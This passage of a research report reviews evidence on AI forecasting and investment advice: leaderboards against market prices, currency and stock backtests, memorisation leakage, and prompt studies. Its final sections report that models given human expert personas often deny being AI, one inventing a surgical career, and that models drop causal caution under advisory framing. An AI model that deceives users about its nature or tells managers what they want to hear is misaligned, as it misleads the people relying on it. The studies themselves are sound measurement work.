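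Four of the ten professionals outranked every bot, so the best individuals are still human. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a user can't assume that a given AI forecaster is as good as the top ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

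These contests compare AI with people, so they can't show whether AI adds any information to a market price. The Financial Times compared AI, people and market prices on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in a backtest starting in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market and, by its own explanation for the April 2026 meeting, "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The system is therefore a reasonable advisor on interest rates, but a user could have read the same trackers directly.

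Good Judgment also reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its example, from September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market price was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. One such success is weak evidence, because if the true chance was 92%, a forecaster who said 100% would still have looked better than the market 92% of the time.

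### What copying the price would score

If a benchmark puts the market price in the prompt, the natural baseline is the score of a forecaster who returns that price unchanged. Dominus (2026) calculated this score for ForecastBench in *The Copier Line*, using 423,396 resolved forecasts. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

A forecaster who submitted the price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, which gives an index of 72.26. The price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate. On 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, its Brier score is 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. That difference of 0.0076 would lower the index to 70.93 for a forecaster who submitted the older price.

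| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.93 |
| The price on the due date, unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The two rows for ForecastBench's own models come from a controlled comparison in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, they did hardly better than saying 50% every time. Seeing it improved 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. But the models would have scored higher still by repeating the price, because they moved away from it too often or too far. In the previous section's formula, the weight they gave their own view was more than twice the best weight.

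Dominus then tested each of 527 entries by repeatedly drawing random samples from the entry's resolved questions to see how much its average adjusted score varied. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate.

An adjusted score of zero corresponds to the fresher price on the due date, which is harder to beat than the price in the prompt. The post therefore isn't quite right to describe the 442 as worse than the price they were shown. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 (75%) score no better than a forecaster that copies the price in the prompt, and 239 (88%) score no better than the due-date price. These shares are weak evidence about the best systems, because the benchmark has tested models as old as GPT-4.

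The correction is necessary because so many tests will produce winners by luck. If all 527 entries were exactly as accurate as the market, a test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate would still declare about 13 of them better. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{527}$$

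Every entry up to that rank counts as a discovery, which keeps the share of false discoveries to at most 5% on average. A single discovery would need a p-value below 0.0001. Cassi's p-value is 0.004, which would be small enough only if at least 43 entries had p-values that low. Only three entries have p-values below 0.05, so none counts as better than the market.

The correction is less strict than a plain test when identifying entries that are worse than the market. With the correction, 442 entries are significantly worse, compared with 437 without it. This is probably because so many entries are clearly worse that the threshold at rank 442 rises to about 0.042, above the plain test's 0.025.

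The uncorrected results for the two leaders are better than this suggests:

| | Adjusted score (negative is better than the market) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, a skill of 17%. Dominus argues that it's fair to read these two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it topped the same leaderboard. Picking the highest of hundreds of scores and then testing it alone brings back the problem the correction is meant to solve. Cassi may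 well have an edge over these prices, but a fair test would use questions that resolve after it was singled out.

Some of the top entries closely track the market price. One anonymous system in the top 30 has 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of it. Dominus says this doesn't prove copying. Half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and on those any competent forecaster will be close to the market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. How closely a forecast matches the price doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it, so the useful measure is how much accuracy the forecaster adds.

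The published index is also a poor guide to progress. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which raised $C$ and lowered the index. Claims of an edge over the market should therefore use the adjusted score.

### Where models come closest to the price

Results differ widely between questions, which the averages don't show. *TimeSeek* tested ten models from 2025 and early 2026 on 150 markets on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money. Each model forecast every market at five points between its opening and its close, with and without web search, and never saw the price. With search, all ten scored worse overall than the market price. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, was 7% worse.

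Sorting the forecasts by the price at the time gives a different picture:

| Market price | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Models that beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | +30% | +22% | 7 of 10 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | +7% | −0.1% | 2 of 10 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | −19% | −43% | 0 of 10 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | −69% | −107% | 0 of 10 |

A price near 50% can mean that traders have little information, so a model that finds more could improve on the price. A price of 95% usually means that traders have strong evidence, and a model that forecasts 80% has probably missed it. Part of the contrast is arithmetic, because the same error lowers skill more when the price is close to 0% or 100%. If a 95% price is accurate, its expected Brier score is 0.0475. A forecast of 80% adds 0.0225, for a skill of −47% relative to the price. The same 15-point error next to an accurate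 50% price gives a skill of −9%.

The pattern also holds for large disagreements. When Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed by more than 20 percentage points from a price between 40% and 60%, the forecast was more accurate than the price in 81% of 68 cases. When it differed by that much from a price below 10% or above 90%, it was more accurate in only 20% of 81 cases. An assistant that strongly disagrees with a price near 0% or 100% should suspect that it has overlooked something.

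Four of the ten models beat the market price a day after the market opened, but all ten were far behind it by the day before the market closed. Search improved every model's forecasts on average, especially on economic data and sport, but it made seven of the ten worse on politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on political questions without search, with a skill of −0.5%, but fell to −48% with search. No model beat the market on political or financial questions.

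These estimates have no confidence intervals, and the group with prices near 50% contains only 129 snapshots, including some of the same market on different dates. The models also forecast as if from past dates, with a search tool that filtered out later pages, so this record isn't fully live. But Dominus found the same tendency in ForecastBench's much larger set of forecasts, where the average entry compared best with the market when the market was least certain.

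### Where the price itself is off

A price can be wrong in a predictable direction, and an assistant could correct that error without any view of its own. A team under Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University looked for such errors in about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Forecasts were well calibrated overall, according to the abstract of the team's 2026 PNAS paper, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). According to the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, they were well calibrated even early on, when information was scarce.

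A better-informed forecaster can beat a calibrated one, despite Tabarrok's comment, "Can't beat that." If it rains on 30% of June days, someone who gives every June day a 30% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but still less accurate than a weather forecast made the day before. Because these prices are calibrated, an assistant can generally quote them at face value, but calibration doesn't establish whether anyone can improve on them.

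Blizovsky (2026), in *Tel Aviv University Study*, a Hebrew news report on the paper, writes that the crowds overestimated probabilities in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. If a market puts the chance of a military strike at 20%, a better estimate may be somewhat lower.

An assistant can't work out the size of the correction from the direction of the bias alone, though. It would need to know how often similar contracts priced at 20% paid out, preferably on the same platform, since a pattern across four platforms may not hold on each of them. It could then apply a fixed rule, such as lowering 20% to 17%, to every question of that kind. The corrected price would still be a naive baseline, because the rule needs no judgment about the particular conflict.

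### Developers who report trading profits

The strongest claims of an edge over market prices come from people who say they have made money with one. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a forecasting startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio that doesn't depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander concedes that the second result could be luck, but he adds that this founder's company had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, and he believes both founders.

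Trading profits can be good evidence, because a trader has to act on a forecast at a price someone else accepts. But these are verbal reports, without trading records to show how many bets the systems made, how large the bets were, or what happened to earlier versions. They also come from a self-selected group, since founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

If bets are fair and there are no fees, the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. Luck would be a poor explanation for the success of a single trader chosen in advance, but a few such winners would be unsurprising among hundreds of thousands of accounts if enough of them bet that aggressively. The first claim therefore deserves some weight, but much less than a complete record of the same trades would.

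Even if the profits are real, the AI's forecasts could still be less accurate than the market price. In the rate-cut example from the previous section, the market is at 70%, the model is at 55%, and such events happen 68.5% of the time. The model's forecast is much worse than the market's, but a trader who follows it and sells the contract at 70 cents makes an average of 1.5 cents before fees, because the model is right that the price is too high. The poor leaderboard scores are therefore consistent with the reported profits.

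A trader can also wait for the few markets where the price seems most wrong, while an assistant has to answer the question it gets. Some trading profits come from reacting to news before other people do, or from price differences between exchanges. Neither helps a user who wants to know the chance of a rate cut next month. The founders' claims suggest that some systems can beat some market prices. That is a reason to test an assistant's forecasts, but not to let it overrule the market before they have been tested.

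### From a leaderboard to an assistant

Live records are useful because the model makes its forecast before the outcome exists, so it can't have seen the outcome in training. But they are slow to produce results. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to its tournament leaderboard, and questions about next year take a year to resolve. By then, developers have often replaced the model. GPT-4.5 led the rankings in October 2025, and within nine months the leading system was level with the superforecasters.

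Detecting a small edge takes many resolved questions. The interval for the superforecasters' edge over the market, from 0.0016 to 0.0354, is wide because only 57 questions had resolved. If results on other questions vary as much, an edge of 0.005 would need about 650 resolved questions before its interval excluded zero. *AIA Forecaster* gained roughly 0.005 by blending its forecasts with heavily traded prices. A season of forecasting would therefore be too short to detect many real edges of a useful size.

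The leading entries are also very different from the assistants most people use. Cassi runs many searches and combines several models for each question, while a chat assistant may answer in seconds from memory. Seeing the price improved the scores of ForecastBench's own models by about 16 points, more than three times the gap between the score from copying the price and the superforecasters' score. Someone who receives a forecast from an assistant should therefore first ask whether it looked up the price.

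Many questions have no market price, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time or how many people will come to an event. ForecastBench's dataset questions are a little closer to these, and in its preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on them by July 2026. But that ranking, too, compares AI with people. Finding out whether a model beats persistence or a base rate requires scoring those simple rules on the same questions.

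## Backtests against the random walk and the index fund

A backtest runs a forecaster on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown. At each date, the forecaster gets the information available then and makes a forecast or a trade. A backtest produces years of results in hours, and a new model can be tested on the same days as an old one, which is impossible in a live contest. But because the outcomes already exist, they can leak into the forecasts through the data, the model's training or the test designer's choices.

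Much of the evidence on currencies and shares comes from backtests against the random walk and the index fund.

### Exchange rates since 1983

In 1983, Meese and Rogoff tested the leading economic models of exchange rates, which explain a currency's value by factors such as money supply, output, interest rates and the trade balance. They fitted each model to data up to a given month, forecast the dollar's rate against the mark, the pound and the yen up to a year ahead, then added a month of data and repeated the process. None of the models was reliably more accurate than the random walk, which uses today's exchange rate as the forecast. Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, note that the models failed even though they were given the actual later values of the economic factors.

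Market efficiency partly explains why the random walk is hard to beat, but it doesn't explain this result, because the models had information that no trader had. *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song, 2025) lists three other difficulties: the link between a currency and the economy changes over time, the samples are short, and nobody knows which model is right.

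A regression can include the variables that move a currency and still forecast worse than the random walk, especially when the sample is short. The random walk predicts no change, so it has nothing to estimate. If a regression has $k$ coefficients and $n$ months of data, errors in the coefficients add roughly $k/n$ of the variance of monthly changes to its squared forecast error. With five coefficients and 100 months, the regression has to explain more than about 5% of that variance to beat the random walk.

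Later work found exceptions, but few that lasted. According to Fan and colleagues, the economist Barbara Rossi confirmed the puzzle in an exhaustive comparison in 2013, and a survey in 2024 found only one influential advance since then. Successes tend to depend on the currency, the horizon and the error measure. Fan and colleagues report that their own method, which lets the weight on each economic factor drift, stay constant or drop to zero for a while, beats the random walk on a range of measures. They compare whole predicted distributions, so part of the improvement may come from predicting the spread around the forecast rather than its direction. That would still help someone planning around a euro payment. But a method designed with the past data at hand also needs a test on later data.

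Agyekum and colleagues tested newer methods by forecasting the monthly average price of a US dollar in Canadian dollars one month ahead, for the 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026.

| Forecast | Typical error, in Canadian dollars | Compared with the random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.0158 | |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 25% larger |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 28% larger |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | 42% larger |
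| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | 44% larger |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 49% larger |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.0308 | 95% larger |

Exponential smoothing, the traditional statistical model, did worst. It extrapolates a trend and a seasonal pattern, and the Canadian dollar has no stable seasonal pattern to extrapolate. All five machine-learning models did better than that, but none had a smaller error than the random walk. (The researchers count linear regression as a machine-learning model.)

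The paper nevertheless reports that linear regression significantly outperformed the random walk, with a p-value of 0.007. That result and the paper's error figures can't both be right, because the significance test compares average squared errors, and by those figures the regression's was about 55% larger than the random walk's.

The random walk in this study was also weaker than it could have been, because it repeated the previous month's average rate. Someone asking an assistant would start from the latest daily rate. If daily rates follow a random walk, the last day's rate predicts the next monthly average with about half the squared error of the previous month's average. An assistant should therefore look up today's rate instead of using a monthly figure, even if monthly figures are easier to find.

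### Ninety-one runs against the index fund

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a backtest called rta-bench-1 in which a language model manages a simulated $100,000. After every fifth trading day, the model receives prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large American companies and replies with buy and sell orders. The orders go through at the next opening price, with trading costs. The model can hold up to ten shares and keeps the rest of the money in cash, which earns interest.

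Six models completed 91 runs over three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Some runs were blind, with aliases instead of company names and day numbers instead of dates. The average returns in the blind runs were as follows.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
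| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| S&P 500 index fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

Every model earned less than the index fund in 2026 and lost less in 2022. On an average day in 2022, the models had only 44% of their money in shares. Anyone who keeps half their money in cash loses about half as much when the market falls, so the smaller losses are not by themselves evidence of skill.

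Alpha is the part of a return that remains after subtracting what the portfolio's exposures would have earned anyway. Wang estimates it with a regression:

$$r - r_f = \alpha + \beta_1 \text{Market} + \beta_2 \text{Size} + \beta_3 \text{Growth} + \beta_4 \text{Momentum} + \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the agent's daily return and $r_f$ is the return on Treasury bills. The market factor is the index fund's return above bills. The other factors are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Suppose bills pay 4%, the index returns 12%, and an agent with half the market's exposure earns 8%. Its alpha is zero, because the 4% return on bills plus half of the index's eight-point lead over bills equals 8%.

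No run had a significant alpha, and the four exposures explained 78% of the median run's return. But with only a year of daily returns, the standard error of a run's alpha was about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with an interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any positive average alpha was probably very small.

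Wang also compared each buy and sell with 1,000 versions that used a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents' runs averaged the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected without skill. If the runs were independent, chance would typically move that average by about three points, so a four-point difference is unremarkable. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th.

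The agents were also poor at deciding when to hold shares at all. At the market's peak in February 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares, and at the bottom in March they had 14%. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. A person who had bought an index fund and held it would have done better than most of these agents that year.

The trend-following rule, which uses moving averages of past prices, earned more than every agent in 2026 and 2020, which shows that even a profitable agent can earn less than a simple rule. But in 2022 it did worse than five of the six models. It was also one of five simple trading rules in the benchmark, and the other four all earned less than the index fund in 2026. Picking the best rule afterwards is the same mistake as picking the best of many models, so these results don't show that trend following is a better default than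 the index fund.

The models are small or mid-sized, and none is among the strongest of late 2026. Cost is probably one reason. A full set of results for one model takes 18 runs (three periods, with and without names, three random seeds), and each run calls the model more than 40 times. The 2026 data are also less useful for newer models. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data extend to June 2026, which leaves less than five months of unseen data. A new model can't be backtested on unseen data until some time has passed.

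The benchmark can't show whether a stronger model would have an edge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest return of the six in both 2026 and 2020, but it had only one blind run per period, and changing only the random seed moved a model's return by an average of 5.2 points. The agents also had no search tools or long-term memory. Event forecasting systems have improved quickly, so a result for mid-sized models may not hold for long. Until someone shows otherwise, though, an assistant that reads only public prices and headlines has no good reason to recommend particular shares over the index fund.

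### How a false edge arises

An error in the timing of news is enough to make a losing trading rule look profitable in a backtest. Wang gives the example of a headline that appears at 16:05, five minutes after the American market closes. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, which pairs this headline with the 16:00 price. The simulated trader then buys on the news at a price from before it came out.

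Wang tried this on the 2026 data with a simple rule: buy a company's stock after it beats earnings estimates or raises its outlook, and bet against it after a miss or a cut. The rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when news was matched by date. It lost 6.7 when each headline was available only after its publication minute and trades were made at the next opening price. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on them seemed to earn 103 basis points each, accounting for more than the rule's entire profit, but lost 8.3 each with correct timing.

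The same thing can happen in a conversation when an assistant reads about strong earnings and concludes that the share will rise, because traders have probably acted on that news already. All five models that traded actively in rta-bench-1 tended to pick shares with good news, yet the news score had a correlation of 0.004 with the following week's return relative to the index. When Wang removed the headlines in tests with two of the models, their returns changed by −0.3 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7.

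A model may also have memorized what happened during the test period. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o to forecast whether quarterly US GDP growth would exceed 2.5%, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. Its accuracy was 97.6% for the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for those after, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after October 2023, the model's actual knowledge cutoff, accuracy fell to 40%.

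The 40% comes from only about six quarters, too few to show that GPT-4o forecasts worse than chance. The same researchers have much more data on the S&P 500. When GPT-4o stated the index's closing level from memory, it got the direction of the day's move right on 81% of about 8,500 days before the cutoff and on 46% of about 290 days after it.

Good instructions can't repair such a test. A correct "forecast" of a known quarter could come from skill or memory. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have memorized the result and be role-playing a forecaster who doesn't know it. Removing names and dates doesn't reliably help either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of an earnings call with the names, places, numbers and dates removed, and the model correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

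A model can remember a period without using that memory in its forecasts. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual shares moved in 2022 (its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves), but showing it the companies' real names did not improve its forecasts. All six models in rta-bench-1 have training data from after 2022, so they could have used remembered outcomes in two of the three periods. They still showed no alpha, which makes the negative result for those years more convincing.

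The choice of shares can also raise a backtest's returns. Wang's 56 companies are today's largest, so the list leaves out companies that have since shrunk. Because of this, equal investments in all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the index fund. Any agent that picked from the list had an advantage of up to 23 percentage points that required no skill. The same bias inflates the trend-following rule's 67.4% return.

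Some models also seem to beat the baseline only because of how researchers report their errors. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compares forecasts of the next day's close of the S&P 500. Using today's close as the forecast gave a typical error of 53.16 index points. Five linear models had errors of about 55, and the best of 12 LSTM networks, a type of neural network for sequences, averaged 54.06.

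They then worked out how such a model could appear to succeed. Some published studies compare forecasts with a smoothed version of the index, which can take 10 to 20 points off the error. Reporting the best of many training runs instead of the average removes another one to three points. Together, these can turn an error of about 55 into a reported 34, which looks 36% better than persistence. Often the paper doesn't include persistence, so readers have nothing to compare the figure with.

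A high correlation between forecasts and prices does not show that a model forecasts well. Even the persistence forecast had a correlation of 0.997, because the index on any day is close to its value the day before.

### Studies that report a profit

Two studies reach more favorable conclusions. Both collected the models' decisions as events unfolded, so memorized outcomes and misdated news cannot explain their results.

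Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran a live contest called Agent Market Arena. Four trading agents, each with five different language models, traded two shares and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. The researchers conclude that such agents consistently outperform buying and holding. Some combinations made large profits:

| | Buy and hold | Best of the 20 combinations |
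|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% |

The right-hand column shows the best result for each asset, chosen after the results were known. The agent with the best results on BioMarin and Ether lost 29% on Tesla and 9% on Bitcoin. A user who had put equal amounts into the four assets and held them would have gained 14.8%. None of the 20 combinations of agent and model matched that across all four assets, and the best, InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1, averaged 10.7%.

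Two months is also very short, and each combination traded through that period only once. The contest compares the agents with holding the same asset, not with an index fund, and its formula for returns leaves out trading costs. One agent had identical returns with all five language models, so the choice of model didn't affect its gains and losses. The contest shows that agents can make money in a given two months, but not that they have an edge.

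The study from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, is harder to dismiss. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the IBEX-35, at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. They then simulated a portfolio by buying shares in the five highest-scoring companies and betting against the five lowest-scoring.

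The portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month when the prompt was a simple request, a margin indistinguishable from zero. With a detailed formula in the prompt, the margin rose to 2.24%. It reached 3.04% when a person also checked the answers and had the models correct their mistakes. Some mistakes were basic, such as using the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, for Amadeus IT Group.

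Three percent a month compounds to more than 40% a year, which would be an extraordinary edge. The figure comes from ten monthly returns for each combination of model and prompt. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk urge caution about the small sample, but still call the supervised results of all four models statistically significant. With ten observations, a t-statistic must exceed about 2.26 for significance at the usual 5% level. Gemini (about 3.1) and Perplexity (about 3.0) exceeded that threshold, but ChatGPT (2.0) and DeepSeek (1.7) did not.

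The study calls its lead over the index "alpha", but it doesn't adjust for exposure to styles such as cheap or rising shares. The formula in the prompt is designed to favor both. It gives 70% of the weight to standard figures such as price relative to earnings, profit growth, debt and recent price gains, which a spreadsheet could calculate. The study lacks a baseline that applies the same formula without a language model. If that baseline had earned just as much, the lead would have come from the formula.

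A smaller problem is that the strategy's description leaves out trading costs, although the portfolio can change every month. Another is that the human corrections could continue after the first trading day, so even if the models used only earlier data, the reviewer might already have seen how prices were moving.

The result may still be real, and it is worth testing for longer against those baselines. The finding for simple requests is the most relevant to ordinary users, because few of them will supply a weighted formula and check every figure. On that evidence, an assistant asked "Which shares should I buy?" should recommend the index fund instead of picking shares itself.

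### A default that still fits the person

An investor who buys an index fund doesn't have to choose which shares to hold, but still has to decide how much of their money to put in shares. A 30-year-old saving for retirement can wait for the market to recover from a crash, but a person who needs a house deposit in two years may not be able to. The same market forecast should therefore lead to different advice for these two people.

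In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models take such differences into account. They invented 1,000 clients who varied in age, income, savings, debt, time horizon and attitude to risk. Four GPT models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. To find out what drove the advice, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions.

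Most of the advice followed a crude rule of recommending shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight in GPT-4o's allocation to shares. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two. It is hard to notice in a single conversation because the explanation can mention the client's age and debts even if they hardly affect the recommendation.

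The newer GPT-5.4 relied less on this shortcut, putting 55% of the weight on risk tolerance. Requiring a web search lowered that only slightly, to 51%, and made GPT-5.4's portfolios more similar across clients. By contrast, search cut the weight on risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocation from 82% to 42%. More market information can therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee advice that is better tailored to the client.

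One objection is that risk tolerance ought to dominate, since standard portfolio theory gives it a central role. Ross and Lo reply that willingness to take risks isn't the same as the ability to absorb a loss, and that people's answers to a single question about risk change with the market. They don't claim to know the correct portfolio for each client, so their study can't measure how much harm the shortcut does. But the house deposit example shows the weakness. If that person says they are comfortable with risk, an assistant that relies only on this answer will put most of the deposit into shares, and choosing an index fund won't protect it from a crash.

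## Prompt experiments on expert roles and admissions of ignorance

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested that developers give a model an expert role in its prompt, according to *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). A role such as "You are an experienced currency strategist" adds no information, so an assistant that can't predict the euro should admit it just as readily with the role as without it.

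Researchers studying expert framing have measured different outcomes. Some counted how often a model discloses that it is an AI. Others checked whether it avoids conclusions the evidence doesn't support, or whether its answers are correct. Expert framing can change one of these outcomes without changing the others, and none of them measures whether a model discloses that it has no edge over a baseline.

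### Admitting to being an AI

Most models readily acknowledge that they are AIs unless their instructions suggest otherwise. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) measured how much this changes when the system prompt gives the model a human career. The audit tested sixteen open-weight models released between May 2024 and August 2025 with six system prompts. Four prompts described a person, such as a financial advisor who had helped hundreds of clients or a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. The other two, included for comparison, were an empty prompt and a description of an AI assistant.

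Diep asked the same four questions in the same order in every conversation: how the model acquired its expertise, where its ability to reason comes from, what the limits of its knowledge are, and how it knows that its account of itself is accurate. Diep ran 50 conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which produced 19,200 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer acknowledged being an AI in any way, for example by mentioning training data or denying human experience.

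| System prompt | Disclosed on the first question | Disclosed across all four |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Empty | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The average for the four careers was 36.2%. Even as financial advisors, the models gave no sign of being an AI in about two thirds of their answers to the first question. In one neurosurgeon conversation, the model recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Diep tried only one wording for each career, so the gap between the financial advisor and the neurosurgeon could come from the wording's emphasis on renown and long experience as much as from the profession.

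Average disclosure in the four careers ranged from 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but model size explained very little of the variation. Two models that reason at length before answering disclosed much less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed in 17.6% of answers, compared with 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B disclosed in 24.4%, compared with 73.0% for the non-reasoning version. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's gpt-oss models also reason first and disclosed in 65% to 70% of answers.

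In a separate run of 12,800 answers, Diep then kept the neurosurgeon role and changed one phrase at a time. The original prompt led to disclosure in 22.7% of answers. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6%, but a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was roleplaying lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the "true nature" instruction ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of almost 90, depending on the model.

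A model told to be a neurosurgeon is arguably following its instructions when it stays in character, but that doesn't help users, who usually can't see the system prompt. The general honesty instruction may have done so little because it leaves open whether playing a part counts as dishonest, whereas the specific permission specifies what to do when someone asks.

The audit measures whether models disclose that they are AIs, not whether they admit that they can't forecast. Inferring one from the other could easily be wrong. The role of a human surgeon contradicts the fact that the model is an AI. A real currency strategist, however, can say that the euro's direction over three months is close to a coin flip, so a model can say it without leaving that role. The model that invented a surgical career also acknowledged uncertainty and limitations in the same conversation.

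Diep's third question was about the limits of the model's knowledge, but the judge checked only for signs of being an AI and ignored general statements about limitations. Scoring the same answers for admissions of ignorance would be an easy next step.

### Advice on weak evidence

A request for professional advice can change an answer even if the prompt doesn't assign the model a role. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four frontier models six short business cases about companies adopting AI. Each case reported a correlation that didn't establish a cause. In one, a company's reports took 40% less time to write after it adopted AI, but it had improved its workflow at the same time.

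Okumura worded each case in two ways and used no system prompt. The academic version asked the model to examine the data logically from the perspective of causal relationships. The advisory version asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a management meeting. Each model answered each version of each case ten times. To count as cautious, an answer had to name a specific problem, such as another change that could explain the result, rather than just say "Please consider carefully."

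In a second run of the advisory version, Okumura followed every answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Cautious, academic | Cautious, advisory | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
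| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Of the answers that had lacked caution in the second run, the follow-up fixed between 71.4% (Gemini) and 100% (GPT 5.5).

Nearly all the cautious answers in the advisory version came from one case, where the question was "How should we judge this?" and 34 of 40 answers were cautious. The other five cases had leading questions, such as how to explain the plan effectively, which presupposed some action, and only 1 of their 200 answers was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference after seeing the results, and because only one case had an open question, something else about that case could be responsible. If the pattern holds for forecasts, "How should I think about the exchange-rate risk?" would get a more honest answer than "Should I convert my euros now or wait?"

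Many of the failing answers showed some caution. The average scores imply that 32 to 42 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 50 failing answers in the first run contained a vague reservation, compared with 16 to 20 of Gemini's 56. But a vague reservation is of little use, because a manager can't tell from it what to check.

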